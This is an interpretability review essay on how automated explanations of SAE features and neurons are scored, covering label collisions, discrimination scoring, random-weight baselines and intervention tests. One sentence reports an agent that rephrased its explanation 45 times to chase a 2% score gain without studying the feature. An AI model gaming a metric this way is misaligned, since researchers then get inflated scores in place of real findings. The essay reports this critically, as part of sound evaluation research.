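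These figures probably overstate the problem for a random sample of the same size. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels concern grammatical number, so the experts were labelling many closely related features. The 101 "plural nouns" features are also spread over 18 combinations of layer and model component, so someone who knows which dictionary a feature came from has five or six candidates on average. Some of the repeats may be one concept that persists across layers. But in a dictionary with millions of features, far more of them fit the same short phrases.

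The experts often knew more than their labels convey. Their notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific text and multiple languages.

McCann expects different features to share a label even more often when machines write the labels, but hasn't measured this. A fair count would have to group labels by meaning instead of counting only identical ones. In Boggust and colleagues' test, the longer English prompt never produced the same description twice, even for one feature, so such labels would score as almost perfectly informative under McCann's formula.

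### Why detection misses collisions

A detection score depends on the explanation and on which test passages activate the feature, not on the other features in the dictionary. If two features activate on the same test passages and share an explanation, they must get the same score, and a score of 0.95 would not show that the explanation uniquely identifies either one.

Features that share a label usually overlap without being identical. Detection can then lower the score only if the distractors include passages on which the other feature fires. For rare concepts, random distractors seldom do. ("Plural nouns" is a poor example of this, since ordinary text is full of them. If a feature fired only on plural nouns in algebra, random distractors would probably expose the label as too broad.)

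Comparing an explanation with an existing label has the same weakness, because a generic explanation that matches a generic label counts as a success. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to evaluate a model trained to write explanations from a feature's decoder direction alone. With the largest model, the explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's labels 56% of the time on the paper's strictest broad sample.

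### Discrimination scoring

McCann's remedy is to use a similar feature's activating texts as distractors. For a feature $f$, the program finds the $k$ features that most often fire on the same texts, the set $D(f)$. For each such neighbour $g$, it draws pairs of texts: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge sees the explanation $E$ of $f$ and gives each text a probability $J$ of activating the feature. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in the right order:

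$$S_{\mathrm{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\right]$$

Suppose features A and B are both labelled "plural nouns", but A fires on plural nouns in algebra and B on plural nouns in other scientific writing. The table gives invented probabilities for four pairs of texts, and each pair lists the A text first.

| Activates only A | Activates only B | Label "plural nouns" | Label "plural nouns in algebra" |
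|---|---|---|---|
| The roots are real | The samples were cold | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.20 |
| Both polynomials factor | The cells divided twice | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.15 |
| These matrices commute | Two enzymes failed | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.10 |
| The exponents cancel | Most fossils broke | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.05 |

With the label "plural nouns", the judge orders two of the four pairs correctly, so the score is 0.5, which is chance level. With "plural nouns in algebra", it orders all four correctly, so the score is 1.0. A detection test whose distractors had no plural nouns would give both labels 1.0.

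The formula counts a tie as a failure, so if the judge answered only yes or no, "plural nouns" would score 0 instead of 0.5. Giving ties half credit, as AUROC does, would fix that. The formula also can't score the worst collisions, where two features always fire together, because there are no texts to draw.

McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this would take about 32 times as much work as one detection score. That estimate seems too high, because the procedure needs 64 judgements per feature, while the detection test of Paulo and colleagues uses 200 passages. The result would be rough, though, with a standard error of about 0.09 for a score near chance.

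An alternative that takes less compute divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, so the score for "plural nouns" would drop from 0.95 to 0.009. But an explainer could avoid this penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

McCann proposes discrimination scoring but does not run it with a judge, so there is no evidence yet of how far the scores of real explanations would fall. The closest evidence is the drop in scores that Delisle and Tan measured when they used distractors from neighbouring features.

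### Features with several meanings

The label "plural nouns" is too coarse for the features it describes. Other features fire in unrelated contexts, and a short phrase has to leave some of those contexts out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A test made only of random text would probably contain neither, so it couldn't show that the label "Socrates" is incomplete.

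The usual test, with half activating examples and half distractors, does better. If the two contexts are equally common, "Socrates" scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and "Socrates or Los Angeles" scores 1.0. But if the judge accepted every activating passage and 40% of the distractors for "famous names", that vague phrase would score 0.80, higher than an exact description of one of the two meanings.

Dictionaries trained on synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, suggest that such features are common. In the paper, a feature's activation correlated better on average with the best "A or B" pair than with the best single concept. Among the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, the correlation was 0.62 with the best pair and 0.45 with the best single concept. Allowing more words didn't help these features more than others. In the length experiment on real models,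 they trailed the others by four to five points at every word limit, so a higher limit apparently doesn't make an explainer look for a second meaning.

The agent in *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four hypotheses about a feature, writes test sentences for each and checks the activations. It then accepts, rejects or refines each hypothesis and combines the accepted ones into a final explanation. Neuronpedia had described one feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

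Across the 12 layers, sentences written from the agent's explanations activated the feature strongly 59% of the time on average, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. The gap in average simulation score was much smaller, at 0.71 for the agent and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. The agent refines its explanations by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, so its explanations were already tuned to the first test. The study also tested only ten features per layer. In a separate comparison, using more hypotheses raised the simulation score only slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with 15.

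Some methods explain each of a neuron's meanings separately. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split a neuron's description into single conditions and group the similar ones, which gives two to five explanations per neuron in most layers. They then rewrite each explanation for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keep the candidate that scores highest in simulation. The method scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher with rewriting than without it.

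Part of this gain probably comes from picking the highest of up to 40 noisy scores. If chance moved each score independently by about 0.03, the highest of 40 equally good candidates would be about 0.065 above their average. The candidates probably share some of that error because they are scored on the same texts, so the inflation from picking the highest score should be smaller.

The number of explanations for a neuron isn't the same as the number of meanings it has. In the paper's worked example, one of the initial descriptions of a neuron concerned words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final explanations mentions calculation, and three of them involve comments or the "#" sign in code.

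*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) measured how much a method gains from several tries. PRISM sorts a feature's strongly activating texts into five groups and writes a description for each group. A model then writes texts from each description, and PRISM scores the description by AUROC on those texts, much as *FADE* measures clarity. The table gives results for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions | Average of five | Best of five |
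|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The best of five descriptions of *other* neurons scores 0.65, as high as the average description of the right neuron. A best-of-five score should therefore be compared with 0.65, not 0.5. The best of five descriptions of the right neuron is still clearly better, but its lead is 0.20 instead of 0.35.

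### When another clause raises the score

Suppose a new clause makes the judge accept an extra share $\Delta r$ of the activating examples and an extra share $\Delta f$ of the distractors. Balanced accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta r - \Delta f)$$

Adding "or Los Angeles" to "Socrates" gives $\Delta r$ = 0.5 and $\Delta f$ close to 0, a gain of 0.25, and the reader learns something. But the score also rises with clauses that add very little information. A clause that covers another 1% of a feature's activating passages and 0.1% of all other text raises balanced accuracy by 0.0045. If the feature fires in one context in 10,000, only about one in 1,000 of the passages that the clause adds will activate it.

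An explainer can raise its score by adding items to an explanation, as long as each item matches activating passages at a higher rate than distractors. *SAGE* explains one feature as "'Darmstadt', 'hamstring' (singular), and 'Armstrong' (surname)" and lists "Amsterdam" and "hamster" among the exclusions. A judge could apply this list almost perfectly, but it doesn't explain why "hamstring" activates the feature and "hamster" doesn't.

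An exclusion in an explanation, such as "but not the surname", can be a real discovery, but it adds almost nothing to the score when the distractors are random, and it lowers the score if it confuses the judge.

Researchers could check whether a clause is worth keeping by scoring the explanation with and without it on new examples and hard distractors. Ma and colleagues' explanations would suit this test because they consist of separate components.

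### Explanations by people, agents and a pipeline

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe how carefully qualified explanations did on an ordinary test. They compared three explanations for each of 27 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. One came from EleutherAI's delphi pipeline and one from an agent that could run experiments on the model. Interpretability researchers wrote the third after trying out prompts and steering the model on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge.

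| Explanation by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best explanation for only one feature. (The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84%, but the first figure is for detection alone and the others are averages.)

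Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence of a ceiling on scores, since many features may have no clean description for further investigation to find. The best score by any method fell from 92% for the five features most concentrated on one token to 77% for the five least concentrated, which fits that view. But a ceiling can't explain why the experts did so much worse than delphi. They were 22 points below the best score even on the most concentrated features, where the ceiling is highest.

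The judge's difficulty with qualified wording explains more. For one feature, delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts scored 59% with the explanation that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". A judge applying their explanation correctly would accept every passage with "so far", plus the few with "thus far" or "to date", so it should have scored about as well. The judge may have treated "so" and "to" as triggers on their own. The embedding scores also suggest that the judge was the problem, because they involve no judge and the experts' explanations scored almost as well as delphi's on them.

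Some of the experts' explanations also described something the test doesn't measure. For a feature that seems to anticipate a next word related to applications, the experts described that effect and scored 55%, while Delphi described the input and scored 85.5%.

Some of the experts' explanations may also simply have been worse. One about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate in manual tests, but they also set the criteria by which they consider the human explanations better. Human explanations don't always score lower, and in Paulo and colleagues' study they had the highest simulation scores.

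Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 19 of 50 delphi explanations failed at least one of their criteria. One used 89 words to list days and time expressions when 14 would have been enough. In one run, the agent rephrased its explanation 45 times, trying for a 2% gain, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and delphi.

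Researchers could help distinguish between these interpretations with a simple experiment in which they rewrite the experts' explanations as short phrases, without changing what they cover, and score them again with the same judge and a stronger one. If the short version "'so far', 'thus far' or 'to date'" scored close to 97.5%, the original wording would have been the problem.

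## Token patterns, random baselines and high scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne got their best scores on features that fire mostly on one token. If a feature fires on every "papers" and on nothing else, the explainer's examples all have that word in brackets, which makes it easy to produce the short, correct explanation "the word 'papers'". The judge then only has to look for that word. Hard distractors don't lower the score, because no passage contains "papers" without activating the feature.

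Such a feature reveals little about the model, since anyone can see the word in the input. A high average score might therefore mean that a dictionary has captured concepts the model learned, or only that it contains many such features.

### Token-lookup tables

Bills and colleagues already had a baseline for this in 2023. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the baseline stores a neuron's average activation on each token in a table, then predicts an activation by looking up the current token and ignoring the rest of the text. In a second baseline, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the top entries in the table.

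Let $\bar{a}_v$ be the average activation on token $v$, which occurs $n_v$ times, and $\bar{a}$ the average over all positions $t$. If the program tests the table on the same text it was built from, the correlation with the true activations is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_v n_v(\bar{a}_v - \bar{a})^2}{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation that lies between different tokens rather than between uses of the same token. In the six-sentence "stop" example, "stop" occurs four times with activations of 10, 8, 6 and 0, so the table predicts 6 for it and 0 for every other word. The fraction is 120/176 and the score is 0.83, the same as for the explanation "the word 'stop'". The correct explanation, which also mentions "don't", scored 0.98, so context adds 0.15.

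The table should come from separate text, because most tokens in a small test occur only once and a table built from that test would predict them perfectly.

A high table score means that the feature largely follows token identity. It isn't a flaw in the test, because the table, unlike Chen's explanation-free rules, uses the words of the test item. A low table score alongside a good explanation suggests a more interesting feature. According to the contributions list of Bills and colleagues, Dan Mossing found many non-trivial neurons, such as ones for similes, by comparing them with token baselines.

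### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its features should score badly if scores measured learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each.

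| Version | Weights | Token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | random, as above | random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | the model's own starting weights, before training | random, but fixed for each token |
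| Control | trained | new random noise at every occurrence of a token |

For each version, they trained ordinary SAEs on several layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE kept the 32 largest coefficients per token and had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and judged 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing AUROC of the trained model and the three randomised ones overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. The smallest models did show a gap, with the random versions of Pythia-70M scoring relatively low. Heap and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier Anthropic study, in which scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

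The overlap doesn't seem to come from poorly trained dictionaries. Results were similar with ten times as much training text on two models, and with a range of dictionary sizes on a third. One check is more worrying for the scores themselves. On Pythia-1B, a deliberately tiny dictionary with only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, yet its features got similar interpretability scores.

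If the judge had relied on the number or position of the marks, it should have done well on the control features too, since the same program built their test items. It failed on them, which suggests that it needed some regularity in the text to do well.

That regularity is probably the token itself. In the random versions, "papers" enters the model as the same vector every time, and the random layers transform this vector without erasing it, so an SAE can learn a feature for the token. In the control, "papers" has a new vector at each occurrence, so the SAE has no stable pattern to learn.

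Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why random weights preserve such structure. Suppose an activation vector is a mixture of a few sparse causes $z$, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ holds one direction per cause and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

This is a mixture of the same causes, with new directions $WD$. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine whether preserving or adding sparsity matters more in real transformers.

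### How abstract a feature is

The paper also measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $v$ in the explainer's examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

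Heap and colleagues also print two randomly chosen features per layer for Pythia-6.9B. The table averages the ten from layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. (The entropy values appear to be rescaled so that 1 is the maximum.)

| Version | Average fuzzing AUROC | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The first two rows cover ten features each, so the gap of 0.09 between them could be due to chance. The difference between layers is more informative. From the first three of these layers to the last two, average entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.39 in the trained model and falls from 0.20 to 0.05 in the random one.

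Average scores hide cases in which a feature from the random model scores higher than a clear feature from the trained model. One feature in layer 16 of the random model fires on the word "record" and scores 0.97. In layer 28 of the trained model, all five printed examples for one feature concern the company Procter & Gamble. A person could label this feature in seconds, but the explainer wrote "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and the score was 0.71.

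An explanation of a token feature can score high and still be wrong. Another feature of the random model fires on "hand", and three of its five examples contain "On the other hand". Its explanation is about body parts and objects held in the hand, and it scores 0.92. In fuzzing, the judge presumably accepts a bracketed "hand" in any sentence. A third feature fires inside words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". Its explanation is about the letters "ol", yet it scores 0.93. The judge can't have applied that explanation literally, and may have accepted any marked fragment of a word.

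Across the sampled features of Pythia-6.9B, those of the random versions tended to score lower the more their activation was spread over different tokens. The trained model also had features with high entropy *and* high scores. One of them, in layer 16, has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. Its examples are street addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany, so it seems to fire on house numbers. (The explanation mentions only numbers used as identifiers or counters, which is too broad.)

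Two dictionaries can therefore have the same average score for different reasons. Suppose half the features of a trained model are token features that score 0.95, and the other half are more abstract and score 0.75. In a random model, 80% might be token features that score 0.93, and the rest might be meaningless features that score 0.53. Both averages are 0.85. Abstract features may even lower the average because they are harder to describe, so a researcher who picks the highest-scoring dictionary could choose the one with more token features.

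Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The control features have high entropy but no apparent meaning. Conversely, if the "don't stop" neuron fires only on "stop", its entropy is 0, even though it depends on the previous word. Entropy doesn't reflect this dependence because it uses only activating examples. A token-lookup table also covers occurrences of "stop" where the neuron doesn't fire, so it would show that the token alone doesn't determine whether the neuron fires.

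### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. The three baselines restrict either the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions:

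- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. They may move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains normally.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

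To score a dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 features at random and gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 strongly activating passages for each. A separate copy of the model then judged 50 activating passages and 50 random distractors. The fully trained SAE had an average accuracy of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one had 0.87 according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the results section. These are single runs. If the scores vary about as much between features as in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, chance could produce a gap of 0.02 and perhaps one of 0.03.

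Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that a decomposition is meaningful. That seems right, but the soft-frozen SAE is much less random than its name suggests. The explanation score depends only on when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and it was trained without constraint.

The decoder could also learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that value, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given target. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen direction could match a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a feature can fire reliably on a concept without one.

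Ordinary training may not move the directions much further, at least early on. One fully trained SAE's reconstruction explained 0.80 of the variation after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to their random starting values, and 0.86 at the end. The baseline's resemblance to a trained SAE may partly explain why it scores nearly as well.

The frozen encoder is the stricter test of the explanation score because random weights determine when its features fire. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, a much smaller share than for the trained SAE. Chance alone would produce fewer, since the score of a judge guessing on 100 items has a standard error of 0.05.

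Paulo and colleagues scored an SAE whose weights were all left at their random starting values. Its features scored about 0.55, close to chance. The table compares the set-ups, but the scores come from different tests, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Control | Language model | Encoder | Decoder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | trained | random | random | about 0.55 |
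| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | trained | random, with a learned threshold | trained | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | trained | trained | near its random start | 0.87 or 0.88 |
| Heap and colleagues, random versions | random | trained | trained | similar to the trained model in larger models |
| Heap and colleagues, control | trained, but with noise as input | trained | trained | near 0.5 |

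The results are compatible because scores are high when the encoder has been trained on activations in which each token has a consistent vector, whether or not the language model has learned anything. A random encoder direction overlaps slightly with the vectors of many tokens, and the tokens it fires on usually have nothing in common. Training the encoder lets a feature fire mainly on one token. In the frozen encoder, a learned threshold may sometimes partly achieve the same effect by leaving only the strongest one or two tokens active.

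Paulo and colleagues' near-chance result shows that the score can detect an untrained SAE, but not that it can detect an untrained language model. The second problem is harder, and it is the one that matters for claims about what a model has learned.

### Features that seem to detect reasoning

In trained models, a feature may also look abstract because the token it responds to is common in a certain kind of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that respond more strongly to reasoning than to other text. They began with a simple test based on tokens, before turning to the counterexamples discussed earlier with hard distractors.

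The researchers first chose candidate features the way earlier studies had. They ran models on 1,000 texts with worked-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, recorded each feature's highest activation in each text, and kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference between the two sets. But reasoning texts also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects the word "wait" would easily be selected.

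The token-injection test checks for that. For each candidate, the program finds the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation and inserts a few of them into ordinary text. It may put three tokens at the start, scatter them, or replace existing words with them. Other versions insert pairs or triples of tokens, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. The effect is the change in average activation divided by the pooled standard deviation $s$:

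$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

Each feature is classified by its strongest effect across all versions. The table totals the main results for two sizes of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The results cover 1,400 candidates from 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

| Class | Effect $d$ | Share of candidates |
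|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the tokens, depending on the combination. These figures include weak effects, some of which could be due to chance because the test keeps the strongest of several attempts. For large effects alone, the range in the main results is 23% to 66%.

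A large $d$ also doesn't mean the feature fires as strongly as it does on real reasoning. Suppose its average activation is 0.2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 on reasoning. If the inserted tokens raise the average to 0.7 without changing the spread, $d$ is 1.0, but the activation is only 7% of its level on reasoning. The paper's averages make this less of a concern. Inserted tokens shifted activation by 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations, depending on the combination, and real reasoning text shifted it by 0.68 to 1.04. The standard deviations in the two comparisons may differ, though, so a direct comparison of activation levels would be better.

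Gemini 3 Pro then wrote counterexamples for the context-dependent features. From each feature's top tokens and strongest examples, it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote text that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and this counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning examples. It also paraphrased the reasoning examples, and a paraphrase counted as a success if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, whichever came first.

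None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as non-reasoning features with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrasing such as "The problem asks".

The standard is strict. A feature fails if a strong model can find a few exceptions in ten rounds, so even a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would fail. Gemini wrote the hypotheses and the counterexamples and also made the final classification. Running the same procedure on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text, would show how often it rejects a good label. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which represents it alone.

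They also suggest why SAEs might represent tokens more readily than behaviour. Suppose the activation for a reasoning text has a stable part of size $a$, caused by a word such as "wait", and a varying part of size $b$ spread over $k-1$ other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. With one dictionary feature per direction, a penalty of $\lambda$ on the coefficients shrinks each one by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The coefficients of the varying part are typically only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in size.

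For example, let $a = b = 1$, $\lambda/2 = 0.2$ and $k - 1 = 100$. The coefficient for "wait" shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero, and only about 1% of the varying part's squared size survives on average. The argument assumes that the dictionary already has these directions and that they are at right angles. Real training could find a better direction for reasoning, so the calculation shows why training can favor token features, but not that it must.

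### Correct explanations of shallow features

These results are easy to misread as showing that the judge is wrong. When a feature fires on "record" and the explanation names that word, the judge's predictions are correct and the high score is deserved. The mistake comes later, when a researcher infers from the score that the dictionary has recovered something the model learned. (The "hand" and "ol" explanations are different, because there the description itself is wrong.)

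The comparison with random models does not show that trained models have only token features. The house-number and Procter & Gamble features suggest otherwise, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. They also mention a more charitable reading, in which a random network performs a simple computation by preserving the structure of its input, and the SAE describes that computation faithfully. A trained model also has to keep track of the current token, so a token feature can be real and even useful to the model.

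Researchers still use the score as evidence of interpretability. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the neurons of a network designed to have few active neurons scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.667 for those of a dense network of the same width. This is good evidence that the sparse neurons are easier to describe. To find out how much of the advantage comes from token detectors, one could score the same sparse network with random weights, or give each neuron a token-lookup table.

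For a single feature, several tests can separate a token detector from something broader.

| Test | Feature that follows a token | Feature that follows a wider meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Token-lookup table | predicts about as well as a good explanation | predicts clearly worse |
| Same token in other contexts | fires | is often silent |
| Token inserted into unrelated text | fires at its usual strength | stays weak or silent |
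| Paraphrase without the token | is silent | still fires |

Many features will partly match both columns. The "don't stop" neuron does not activate on "bus stop", like a feature with a wider meaning, but it probably would not activate on "keep going" either, like a token detector. For such features, the pattern of results is more informative than a single label.

For a whole dictionary, the best comparison is with the same pipeline run on a model with random weights. The two models' average scores can be equal for the reasons given above, so a study should compare how many features both score well and clearly beat their token-lookup table. If the trained model has many more of these, they are unlikely to come from the input alone. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend training their three frozen baselines beside any new SAE design. This tests a different claim, that the design learns better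 features than a partly random one.

Even a feature that passes all these tests might play no part in the model's output, so *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) adds a test that intervenes on the neuron.

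## Predicting when a feature fires and predicting what it does

A researcher who labels a feature "days of the week" may mean that it fires on days of the week. They may also mean that the model uses the feature to handle those days, so that changing it would change what the model writes about them. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only the first claim, because the judge predicts activations and nobody changes the feature. The token-injection test doesn't test the second claim either, because it changes the text rather than the feature.

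A label can correctly predict when a feature fires without predicting what it does. Later layers may not use the feature, or other features may carry the same information, so that removing one makes no difference. A feature can also have a strong effect that its label doesn't suggest. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on words such as "Election" and "Inauguration" and makes "week", "day" and "year" more likely to follow. It probably helps the model write phrases such as "election year". The label "political events" might score well in detection, but it wouldn't predict what happens when the feature gets stronger.

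### Testing the best GPT-4 explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested both claims. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which each neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each token fit the explanation.

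On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the items that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the items on which the neuron fired. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. The neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

These are high error rates for OpenAI's most confident explanations, though the definition of firing may account for some of the errors. Any activation above zero counted as firing, whereas the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but all 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation for F1 to correlate with.

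To test the second claim, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". The program runs the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, stores the neuron's activation $z$, and inserts it into the run with 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. For a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, the condition is

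$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

where $M_{a \leftarrow z}$ is the model with neuron $a$ fixed at $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer. The score is the share of prompt pairs that meet the condition. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing years, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer, so they swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's score for an explanation that named the concept, and by how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant tokens in the test prompts. Groups chosen by explanation did better than random groups on numbers, but about the same on most tasks. Groups chosen by firing did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking produced 80% of the whole layer's effect.

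The firing-based ranking found influential neurons without using any information about their effects. Knowing when a neuron fires can therefore help predict what it does, at least on those prompts. GPT-4's explanations may have been a poor guide to the neurons' effects partly because so many of them were wrong about when the neurons fired.

### Intervention scoring

The swap works only if an explanation implies a definite answer to some question. Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for effects of any kind. It starts with 40 passages, each cut off after the first token on which the feature fires. For ten of them, the program strengthens the feature and shows Llama 3.1 8B which next tokens became more likely. If those tokens are "4", "10" and "40", the explanation might be "numbers".

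For the other 30 passages, the studied model writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The judge, also Llama 3.1 8B, reads each text followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The program then records the probability that the explanation comes next. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}[\log p(z \mid g)]\Big]$$

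Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the explanation, $i$ is a text written with the intervention and $g$ is one written without it. If the explanation has a probability of 0.001 after $g$ and 0.008 after $i$, that prompt contributes ln 8, or about 2.1.

The score is meaningful only at a fixed strength. A strong enough push can make the model repeat a single word, and an effect like that is trivially easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities from $p$ to $p_I$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

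$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_I)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_I) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_I(v)}$$

If an intervention raises the probability of "trust" from 1% to 20% and lowers all other probabilities in proportion, the divergence is 0.18. If it raises "trust" to 90%, the divergence is 2.2. For each feature, the program searches for the intervention strength that gives the chosen divergence.

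Steering every feature at the same strength wouldn't be fair, because some need a much higher strength to have the same effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) partly predicted the strength needed from how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a random SAE, and higher with their own explanations than with shuffled ones. Scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones.

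Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores in layer 32, and little correlation with them in early layers or in layer 41. Fuzzing was used to score explanations written from activating passages, while intervention scoring was used on separate explanations written from the tokens that became more likely. The negative correlation therefore means only that features whose inputs were harder to describe had effects that were, on average, slightly easier to describe. It doesn't show that a good explanation of a feature's inputs is a bad guide to its effects.

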